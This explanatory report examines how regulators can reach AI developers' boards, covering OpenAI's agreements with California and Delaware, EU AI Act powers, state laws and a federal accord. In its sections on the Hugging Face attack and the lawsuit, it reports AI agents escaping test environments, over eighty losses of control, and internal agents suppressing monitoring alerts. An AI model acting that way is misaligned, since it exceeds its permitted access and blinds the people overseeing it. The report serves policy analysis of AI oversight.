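A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer, and one of the job's older duties is to protect charities. A charity has no shareholders who can sue if its directors misuse its money, and the people it exists to help may never have heard of it, so the attorney general acts for them. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to benefit everyone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) therefore identifies "all of humanity" as the beneficiaries whom Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had authority because his state's charity statute covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California.

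The two attorneys general could take a charity's directors to court themselves, which gave them legal power over OpenAI's directors that they would not have over Meta's. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that Bonta and Jennings could still step in after the restructuring if the nonprofit's directors kept company directors who undermined the mission. On this view, they could also act if the SSC released a dangerous model for commercial reasons. That case would be hard to win without the committee's papers, because it would depend on the directors' reasons for their decision.

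### What OpenAI wanted from them

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a public benefit corporation would run its business and that the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Jennings had opened a review in October, after news of the plan got out. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the deal. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) that his investigation took a year and a half.

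OpenAI did not need a permit from either attorney general, but it needed them not to sue, because they could have asked a judge to block the restructuring. Even a lawsuit that OpenAI won might have been very expensive, because some of its funding depended on the restructuring. According to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, the Japanese investor SoftBank had put in $30 billion and could take back $10 billion if the restructuring fell through. OpenAI's lawyers also told Bonta that many potential investors had stayed away because of the company's unusual governance. They presumably meant this as a reason to let the plan go ahead, but he could also see from it how valuable his cooperation was to OpenAI.

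In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit from control. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta's office in a letter that the nonprofit's board had decided this after "serious deliberation" and engagement with both attorneys general. Jennings's office gives much the same account, which makes it less likely that OpenAI was just flattering Bonta. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's boards, also acknowledged that discussions with the two states had changed the plan.

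Elon Musk was also suing OpenAI, and former employees and a coalition of California nonprofits were campaigning against the plan. One concession, the nonprofit's sole power to appoint the company's directors, may even have suited OpenAI's directors. Not For Private Gain cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover bid from Musk. The appointment power has much the same effect.

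| Subject | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's control | A minority shareholder's rights | Sole power to appoint the company's directors |
| Safety decisions | Directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests | Directors consider only the mission |
| Power to halt a release | None for the nonprofit | The nonprofit's SSC has it |
| Independent directors | No requirement | A majority of the company's board |
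| The nonprofit's stake | Reportedly 9% to 19% of the company | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold |
| Attorneys general | Almost no oversight of the company | Oversight through the nonprofit, and of the agreed terms |

The gains look smaller when compared with OpenAI's previous structure. The nonprofit lost its direct management of the business and its right to all profits above a cap. Not For Private Gain points out that the right to extra shares also gives the nonprofit a financial reason to favour speed. Yet the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee is supposed to slow the company down.

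Bonta and Jennings could have asked for more. The coalition of over sixty members wanted them to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent charity. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* describes the precedent of Blue Cross of California, which moved assets into a for-profit business in the 1990s and then gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock. The attorneys general may have expected to lose such a fight, or thought a settlement with continuing contact was better than a forced transfer. Nobody outside the talks knows what they asked for and failed to get.

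Bonta also wanted OpenAI to stay in California. Six of the nine background clauses in the California Attorney General's memorandum are about the company's ties to the state or the jobs and money it brings. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reported that by 2026, investment in AI companies had helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, and that half of that investment was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. A bank supervisor may also worry about harming the economy, but one company rarely matters this much to the budget of the government that employs its supervisor.

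### A letter about children

In September 2025, while the talks continued, the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about ChatGPT's conversations with children. News reports had linked such conversations to recent suicides. The attorneys general reminded the directors that the restructuring plan "is subject to review", as Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?* notes. WJBC quoted passages in which they called the deaths "unacceptable" and told the board that safety "will be required and enforced by our respective offices".

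Unlike most letters that AI developers receive, this one was addressed to the directors and came from officials who had something the directors wanted, but it had little effect on the final agreement. In paragraph 12 of the memorandum it signed the following month, OpenAI commits to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". The word "continue" means OpenAI doesn't have to do anything new, and the paragraph specifies no measure or date, so an official trying to enforce it would struggle to say what counted as a breach. By contrast, paragraph 7 lists six kinds of corporate change that need the nonprofit's written approval, and some of the items specify classes of shares.

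OpenAI added protections for minors over the following year, and the letter may have encouraged some of them. But by November 2026, at least eight states were suing the company over harm to children and adults, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Most of the contact that outsiders can see was between lawyers. The letter went to the board, but no reports indicate that the board took part in the meeting before it. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* describes it as a meeting with OpenAI's legal team in Wilmington, Delaware. Renny Hwang, a deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company, signed the memorandum on behalf of the nonprofit, and no director signed it. The nonprofit's board had to approve the restructuring and presumably discussed the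 terms.

### What California can ask for

The memorandum gives California several rights to meetings and information, each with its own limits.

| Paragraph | What California's attorney general gets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | A copy of the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, and of any major changes to it | No right to records of how the SSC uses it |
| 11 | Advance notice of major changes to the SSC's authority | No set notice period |
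| 18 | Semiannual meetings with members of the nonprofit board's Mission and Strategy Committee | The SSC has no duty to attend |
| 18 | Quarterly meetings with senior company staff, and more "as needed" | Managers choose what to bring |
| 18 | "Timely information" about operations and progress towards the mission | No right to particular documents |
| 19 | 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a cut in its special shareholder rights or a headquarters move out of California | Does not cover safety incidents |
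| 20 | Outside experts at the nonprofit's expense, and documents on request | Only for reviewing the changes in paragraph 19 |
| 24 | A San Francisco court to settle disputes | No set penalty for a breach |

The right to meet with directors is the most unusual of these rights, but the meetings are with the Mission and Strategy Committee, which may not know much about dangerous tests. That committee is a natural choice for a charity supervisor, whose first concern is whether the charity is keeping to its purpose. After an AI agent escapes, though, the attorney general would want to see Zico Kolter and the SSC. The nonprofit has only eleven directors, so some could serve on both committees, which would lessen the problem. The memorandum does not name the Mission and Strategy Committee's members.

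Paragraph 18 also does not exclude managers from the meetings. OpenAI and the attorney general's office work out an agenda beforehand, which helps directors prepare but also gives managers time to brief them. A meeting could easily turn into a presentation. Bonta could ask to see the directors alone, and they might agree, but the memorandum does not require them to.

It also contains no promise of confidentiality. Under paragraph 25, no other understanding between the two sides is binding, so a director could not rely on an informal assurance that a conversation was off the record.

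Paragraph 20 shows that the lawyers could write a strong right to information when they wanted to. If OpenAI plans one of the corporate changes in paragraph 19, its notice must include all the facts that matter, and an incomplete notice does not count. The attorney general can request more information and must receive it promptly. If OpenAI decided to move its headquarters to Texas, for example, California could demand documents and make the nonprofit pay for experts to study them. But if AI agents escaped from a test, the memorandum would entitle California only to "timely information", and OpenAI would be the first to interpret that phrase.

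There are gaps on the corporate side too. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's certificate of incorporation lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but they need the nonprofit's agreement to remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors could use this power to remove a director who had sided with a regulator. The nonprofit's own shares would make such a vote hard to win, but paragraph 19 would not require OpenAI to warn California in advance.

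The memorandum is still much more than a voluntary pledge. It has no expiry date, and neither side can end it alone. Bonta's promise not to oppose the restructuring also depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. If OpenAI turned out to have hidden something important, he could argue that the promise no longer bound him. By then, though, hundreds of billions of dollars of investors' money would be at stake, and a judge would be reluctant to order the restructuring undone.

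### Delaware's version

Jennings issued a statement of no objection on 28 October 2025, on condition that OpenAI make similar commitments. According to Not For Private Gain's comparison, paragraphs 16 to 18 of the statement match California's terms on meetings, notice and experts. The differences are mostly about location. Only California's memorandum commits OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state and to give notice before moving them.

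Involving two offices has some advantages. If they meet OpenAI separately, they can compare what each has heard. Jennings also has a particular interest in the directors' conduct, because their duties come from Delaware law. Soon after the deal, she said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

A lawyer in her office described the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from the company's early years, as "one of the key concessions". In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help that rival instead. The two agreements require the company to adopt the charter as its principles. But OpenAI has not put the promise in its certificate of incorporation, which Not For Private Gain argues is necessary to make the promise legally binding. The directors could be asked at a semiannual meeting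 how they would recognise such a rival and who would decide, to find out whether anyone has thought about the promise since 2025.

### From meetings to subpoenas

The memorandum's first serious test was the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the company's review, but the attorneys general also needed information of their own.

Suppose an official in Bonta's office had consulted the memorandum on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. She could have asked senior managers for an urgent meeting, but the directors could have waited for their next semiannual meeting, because the words "as needed" apply only to senior managers. She could have requested the test logs and the papers that had gone to Kolter, but she could not have demanded them. A worried director might have helped. If refused, she would have been left arguing over the meaning of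 "timely".

By this time the attorneys general had also given up their strongest leverage. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to finish its restructuring, so every month of delay put pressure on the company. Once the restructuring was done, OpenAI no longer needed anything so urgent from either of them. That could change, because OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. If the sale involved reducing the nonprofit's special rights, California would get 21 days' notice and another chance to bargain.

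Bonta used powers that do not depend on the memorandum. He announced a formal investigation in August and served an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported the company's reply that it looked forward to providing information about the incident and its response. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported on 2 November that Jennings's office had also served a subpoena.

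California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Neither law requires a defendant to have a connection with a charity, so Bonta could bring the same kind of case against Google or Anthropic. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes one claim under each law. The unfair competition claim is that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other people's systems. The public nuisance claim is that unsafe testing threatens the public and that the possible harm outweighs the testing's social value. Neither claim alleges that OpenAI broke the memorandum, although the case is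 in the San Francisco court that paragraph 24 of the memorandum chose for disputes.

The attorney general is suing both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board is supposed to keep the company safe. Lawyers for the foundation directors who might have been his allies inside OpenAI will now probably want to approve anything those directors say to his office.

The penalties alone are unlikely to worry OpenAI. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted one violation per defendant for each of eighty incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. The state could argue for a far higher count, such as one violation for each customer that OpenAI misled. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be a much larger sum.

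An injunction would probably matter more. A judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, much as a supervisory finding would, but only after the state had proved its case or shown that the matter couldn't wait. A bank examiner can require a fix within weeks and revise the demand if it turns out to be wrong. Courts can also revise their orders, but doing so takes another round of argument.

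Different staff seem to have handled the memorandum and the lawsuit. Elizabeth Kim signed the memorandum for the attorney general, and she is not among the eight lawyers listed below Bonta on the complaint. Switzerland's FINMA similarly separates supervision from enforcement. But in California both groups work for the same elected official, who announced the lawsuit in a press release titled *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), so OpenAI's directors would be unwise to count on the separation.

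### Did OpenAI withhold information?

Bonta alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, the company refused to give his office detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and responded to his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". No court has ruled on these allegations, which the state makes "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but has not yet proved them.

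OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the company had "engaged—and will continue to engage—constructively" with Bonta's office. He pointed to its "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models had done, and complained that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company's steps included publishing detailed technical and independent reports.

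Both accounts could be largely true, since OpenAI may have been open about Hugging Face and much less open about everything else. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than eighty times during testing. International Business Times UK notes that these were the company's own reports, not eighty confirmed cyberattacks. An investigator will still want to know what happened each time, and a published report on one incident doesn't cover the others.

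Timing may explain part of the dispute, since only about seven weeks passed between the September subpoena and the lawsuit, and large companies often take longer than that to collect and review documents. Some of the redactions may cover legal advice. But the state alleges that OpenAI refused to comply, not just that it was slow, and says the communications OpenAI did send were with outsiders. Those would reveal little about what engineers told managers or what managers told the board.

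The figure of eighty is also evidence in favour of private contact. OpenAI gave it to the attorney general's office, and it became widely known only when he sued. Nobody has said whether OpenAI disclosed it in a meeting or in answer to a subpoena. If managers volunteered it at a quarterly meeting under paragraph 18, that meeting produced the most important fact in the case, but if the office needed a subpoena to get it, the meetings had failed to bring it out.

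The lawsuit might make such admissions rarer, because Bonta used several of OpenAI's own disclosures against it and other developers' lawyers will have noticed. According to the Associated Press, he cited its October announcement that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and research it published a month later on how much harder capable models are to supervise. The complaint also quotes a warning about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which it attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. The wording closely resembles the statement that Paul Christiano, a former employee, published when he joined the nonprofit's board. A regulator that wants companies to be candid has to avoid punishing them for it, but it would be absurd to ignore eighty losses of control because the company admitted them.

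### Did the meetings take place?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that the meetings took place. If OpenAI and Bonta's office kept to the schedule, they would have held two quarterly meetings with managers and one meeting with directors before the Hugging Face attack. By the time of the lawsuit, they would have held four with managers and two with directors. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreements in September 2026, it found nothing public about how often the meetings happened or what anyone discussed. It marked the commitment "presumed compliant", mainly because it had no sign of a breach.

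The whole review has the same uncertainty. Of twenty commitments, the reviewers could confirm that OpenAI was keeping five and presumed that it was keeping another eight. They thought it might be breaking three, including the rule that directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety matters. The other four were partly met, unclear or not yet due. The reviewers had opposed the restructuring and were hardly inclined to give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but they had little evidence on the eight commitments they presumed it was keeping.

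Even frank meetings in the spring might not have helped, because OpenAI's own staff had not understood the early signs. Still, one OpenAI employee later said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so if an official had asked in May whether agents had ever left their test environments, someone might have checked.

The meetings may also have had effects that no one announced. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, and in September the nonprofit appointed Christiano, several weeks before the memorandum's deadline. OpenAI had good reasons to do both without prompting from Bonta or Jennings, but the public record would probably look the same if one of them had urged the directors to take either step.

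The lawsuit suggests that, by November, Bonta no longer expected to get what he wanted by asking. It does not prove that private contact failed, since a supervisor can have useful meetings with a bank for years and still take it to court. Reuters reported in *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* that Bonta repeated his case against the company in his newsletter of 22 November. Neither side has said whether the meetings will continue while they are in court.

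The case may eventually reveal more, because California's lawyers could question directors under oath about what they heard in June and July. Kolter's account of his committee became public only because Musk sued. In the meantime, Bonta or OpenAI could publish the dates of the meetings and who attended. That would show whether any director had met the attorney general's staff before the attack, without disclosing what they said.

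## What access do AI laws and voluntary commitments give to regulators?

California can ask to meet OpenAI's directors because OpenAI signed an agreement allowing it. No AI law gives a regulator the same right at Google, Meta, Anthropic or xAI. AI laws entitle officials to a good deal of information, and in Europe a developer that refuses to provide it can face a very large fine. But these laws mostly address the company as a whole and let it decide who replies.

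Officials can write to a director without a law that authorizes it, but they need one to require anyone to answer, or to require managers to show directors information they might otherwise never see.

### What Europe can demand

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act covers any company that offers general-purpose AI models in the EU, including American companies, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it against them since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office handles most of the enforcement. Until August the office could only engage with developers informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, but it now has three powers, which escalate from asking questions to issuing orders.

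Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the technical documents that the act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Each request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. If the Commission were checking how a developer manages risk, it could probably justify asking for the papers that went to the board, though the developer might contest that.

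Someone with authority to represent the company, by law or under its own rules, must answer. At a Delaware company that usually means an officer such as the chief executive or the general counsel, because one independent director can't normally speak for the company. Outside lawyers may answer too, although the company remains responsible for their mistakes. A developer could therefore receive a binding request and answer it in full without any independent director seeing it.

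If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself under *Article 92* of the AI Act. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, the act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, officials may ask for access to the model's weights and the computers that host it, and for every level of access that the company's employees have. They can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what they were testing.

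The Commission chooses any outside experts for these tests, whereas in Britain the firm usually picks the skilled person who reviews it. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous twelve months. That could count against METR and Apollo Research, which OpenAI has invited to assess its models from the inside.

Testing a model can show that it is dangerous, but not whether the company's directors knew. Officials would be better able to find that out through the "structured dialogue" that the AI Office may hold with the company before requesting access to the model. Article 92 lists the company's internal testing, its safeguards and "other internal procedures" among the subjects of this dialogue. An official could ask how a worrying test result reaches the board and suggest that the chair of the safety committee attend, though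 the company would be free to send a compliance manager instead.

The third power is to request changes. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence that the developer broke the act. But a ban on selling a model in Europe would have been an awkward response to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was still testing its agents when they escaped.

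Article 93 also lets a developer offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and drop the matter. This could be a more useful way to reach directors. California's agreement with OpenAI came out of similar bargaining. A developer whose agents had escaped might commit, for example, to send every containment report to its independent directors within a week. The Commission would need to agree that this reduces the risk, which seems reasonable if slow reporting had allowed the escape to continue. If the developer later broke the commitment, the Commission could reopen the case.

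The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The limit is the same whether the developer withholds documents, misleads officials, blocks a test or ignores a request for changes. The article provides fines only for the company, not its directors, so the act has no equivalent to the personal accountability of British bank directors under the Senior Managers Regime.

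Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. This would be a good time to send the findings to the independent directors too, though they might not see all the evidence. The company's outside lawyers and experts can normally read the Commission's file without redactions, but the company itself receives versions with other people's business secrets removed. The directors might have to rely on a lawyer's assurance that the redacted passages made no difference.

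### What the European code expects of a board

The AI Act doesn't give boards a specific job, but the code of practice that accompanies it does. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk among five levels of a company, according to Security Management's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers*. The top level is "the management body in its supervisory function", which at an American company means the board when it oversees managers.

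A developer can give this oversight to another suitable independent body. OpenAI could presumably name its nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The other levels are managers, operational teams and internal and external assurance providers, though the code includes assurance providers only where a company has them. The code is fairly clear about who should provide oversight but has little detail on how often they should meet or what they should read.

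Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. A company that signs can use the code to show that it is meeting its duties under the act, while others have to show this another way. The code has no fines of its own, but the Commission must take a developer's commitments under it into account when setting a fine under the act. The Commission could also use its power to request information to find out whether a developer's oversight body has ever discussed systemic risk, which a year of minutes would show better than an organisation chart.

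### The first binding requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than thirty companies in America, Europe and Asia had received information requests. The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Some of the requests were about safety and security, including how developers use outside evaluators and how they monitor models already on the market. The others were about copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that about ten companies had received the safety and security requests and about twenty had received the copyright and training data requests, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć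 nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The Commission also sent companies guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives a higher figure of more than thirty companies for the copyright group alone, and dates the requests to 29 August. According to the article, those companies had not published the required summaries of their training data and had ignored an invitation to informal talks with the AI Office before they received the legal demand.

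Informal contact remains the office's normal method. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice for checking compliance and clearing up questions, and says it will use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough. This closely resembles bank supervision, but the word "technical" suggests that the participants are mostly engineers and compliance staff. None of these accounts of the talks or the August requests mentions a director.

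The Commission could involve boards without a new law by asking each developer to name the independent director who reviewed its answers on safety. Developers might object that the act doesn't require a director to review them. Even if a developer refused, the AI Office would learn something about who was overseeing the risk.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that both laws require the same safety frameworks and public reports on new models. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

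Such a developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that one incident involving a model could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover the company's "internal governance practices", but neither law requires the board to read or approve it.

Voluntary promises in the framework can still become legal duties that involve the board. For example, a large developer's framework might promise that the board's safety committee will review test results before every launch. If managers launched a model before the committee received the results, the state's attorney general could sue, because New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* penalizes large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks.

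Lawyers who draft frameworks will have noticed this, and some may write "appropriate senior review" instead of naming a committee. A company can also remove a promise later if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. A regulator that wants boards to be involved should watch for those changes and read the justification whenever a company takes a decision away from its directors.

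SB 53 also requires large developers to let employees who work on catastrophic risks report dangers anonymously inside the company. The developer must share those reports, and its responses to them, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing doesn't receive that report. New York's act has no equivalent.

This provision could have helped with a problem like Blue Bell's. But an employee has to recognise the danger first, and managers may then summarise the complaint in a way that makes it sound trivial. An official who met a director could still usefully open by asking what employees reported last quarter and what the company did about it, though SB 53 does not oblige the director to answer.

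### A bank regulator for AI?

Developers send information to very different agencies in the two states. California's developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. New York's amended act creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

The department's staff already know how to write a finding to a board and check whether a company has acted on it. Developers will pay for the new office, with the department setting each one's share of the costs, which removes one obstacle to hiring the experts the office needs. So far, though, the act gives the office few of a bank examiner's powers, and no right to inspect a developer's premises, interview its staff or demand its board minutes.

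Each large developer will send the office a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of the catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. California's SB 53 provides for similar summaries. Companies write the summaries themselves, so an official would have trouble spotting what they had left out.

Each large developer must also file a statement that identifies its major owners and three people who will answer officials' questions. None of the three has to be a director, and a company will probably choose lawyers or policy staff. Officials who use only those contacts would then deal with the board through managers.

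The office could improve on this, because it decides what information the statement must contain and can make rules requiring additional reports that would help safety and transparency. For example, it might ask for the name and contact details of the independent director responsible for safety, or ask developers to report when the board first heard about a serious incident. A developer could challenge a rule that went too far, but a requirement to fill in one more field on a form would be hard to challenge.

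Officials could also keep secret some of what they learned. New York exempts incident reports and assessments of internal risks from its public-records law. The exemption doesn't mention meeting notes, so a director who spoke frankly to the office would have weaker protection than a company that sent it a report.

A large developer cannot legally develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file. Filing differs from getting a licence because the act doesn't tell officials to judge whether a developer is safe before they accept its statement. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid charges.

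For more serious failures, such as not reporting an incident or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and as in New York, the attorney general has to go to court. The €600 million fine in the European example is at least 200 times New York's highest penalty for a single violation.

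### When does an escape have to be reported?

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", while California gives them 15 days. Both states require developers to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's deadline starts when a developer decides that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition is demanding because, under such a rule, a state could argue that OpenAI knew enough about the Hugging Face attack to form that belief before it realised that its own models were responsible.

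But the attack might not have been reportable. Under New York's definition, loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. California's wording is almost the same. No one appears to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and nothing suggests it caused damage on the scale of $1 billion.

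That leaves a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such behaviour doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI's agents were being tested on their hacking ability, so a state could argue that the test wasn't designed to make them escape. OpenAI could reply that breaking out through a security flaw isn't deception.

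Many of the more than eighty losses of control that OpenAI described to California might fall outside the definition for similar reasons. These cases are especially useful to a regulator that wants to warn directors early, because they show weak controls before anyone gets hurt. New York's office may be able to use its rule-making power to request reports on them. Otherwise it would depend on the quarterly summaries or on companies choosing to report them.

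### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach that gives boards a larger role than either state law does. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

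CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) describes "four layers of controls and audits" in the one-page document. Each company promises internal controls to monitor what its models can do, an internal team to run those controls, and independent external auditors. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, the fourth layer is an independent committee that oversees the teams.

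Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes from two of the commitments: the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and the companies will try to ensure that their tools don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Both would have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

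The accord resembles the arrangement that Schuett recommended for developers. It would be a real change at companies whose boards had no committee for AI risk, and it could give a regulator a specific group of directors to write to. At Meta and SpaceX, though, the founder could still replace those directors.

However, the accord states no requirement to send the auditors' findings to the government and no penalty for breaking its terms. If an auditor told a committee that a model was escaping from its tests, the committee could keep that to itself without breaking any stated term. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that the agreement seems to have no legal force and that Trump presents it as the industry regulating itself. Only executives signed for the companies, although the accord assigns its last layer to independent directors.

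### What has the Super Intelligence Force done?

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI and its dealings with AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), leads it. El Cronista lists three other senior officials, including Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

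Trump's announcement didn't explain what authority the group would have, and nothing published at the time gave it a role in enforcing the accord. Clayton pointed to finance as a possible model, where the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked with the industry to develop ways of measuring risk. Those agencies could compel banks and brokers to cooperate, but his group has no comparable power over AI developers, and Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation.

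The Justice Department set up its own task force as its main point of contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's concerns as the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and fraudulent companies. The task force will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The tasks listed in the article do not include overseeing how developers are governed.

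Officials from Clayton's group met representatives of the six signatories on 3 December and set some dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also committed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

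At a listed American company, the board's audit committee hires the accountants so that managers don't choose the people who check their figures. Under the accord's timetable, though, a company could hire its AI auditor a month before the committee first meets, and the directors would then inherit an auditor whom managers had chosen. They could correct this by reviewing the appointment at their first meeting and asking the auditor to report to them without managers in the room.

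The dates do give officials something to check. In February 2027 Clayton could ask each company whether the committee had met, who sat on it and whether it had heard from the auditor. A company that refused would face embarrassment and might anger the president. If a company falsely claimed in public that its committee was reviewing compliance, Ferguson's FTC might also be able to sue it for deceiving customers. The suit would be over the false statement, and the accord would still be voluntary.

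The US government is also seeking access to models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump signed an order in June 2026 on federal review of powerful models before their release, with a period of 30 days instead of the 90 in an earlier draft. Such reviews could give officials independent knowledge to take to a board, but the officials would still need a way to reach the directors and get an answer.

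### Who do auditors and embedded evaluators answer to?

Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of developers. How much an audit helps directors depends on who hires the auditor and who sees the report before managers can soften it.

Two California proposals would make auditors easier to find. SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have had private bodies certify developers' safety practices with the state's approval. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A board's safety committee could hire an auditor from such a register if managers didn't control the committee's budget.

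Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further in one respect by promising to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who spend months inside a developer may notice problems that a yearly audit would miss.

The pledges are promises to the public, so the companies that made them can revise them. Neither gives a regulator a right to the evaluators' findings. Evaluators can warn the public only if the company lets them publish what they find, and they can warn the board only if they have a way to reach it. Ideally, the evaluators would meet the safety committee privately on fixed dates and be free to say if managers had restricted their work. A regulator could then ask the committee's chair what the evaluators had said.

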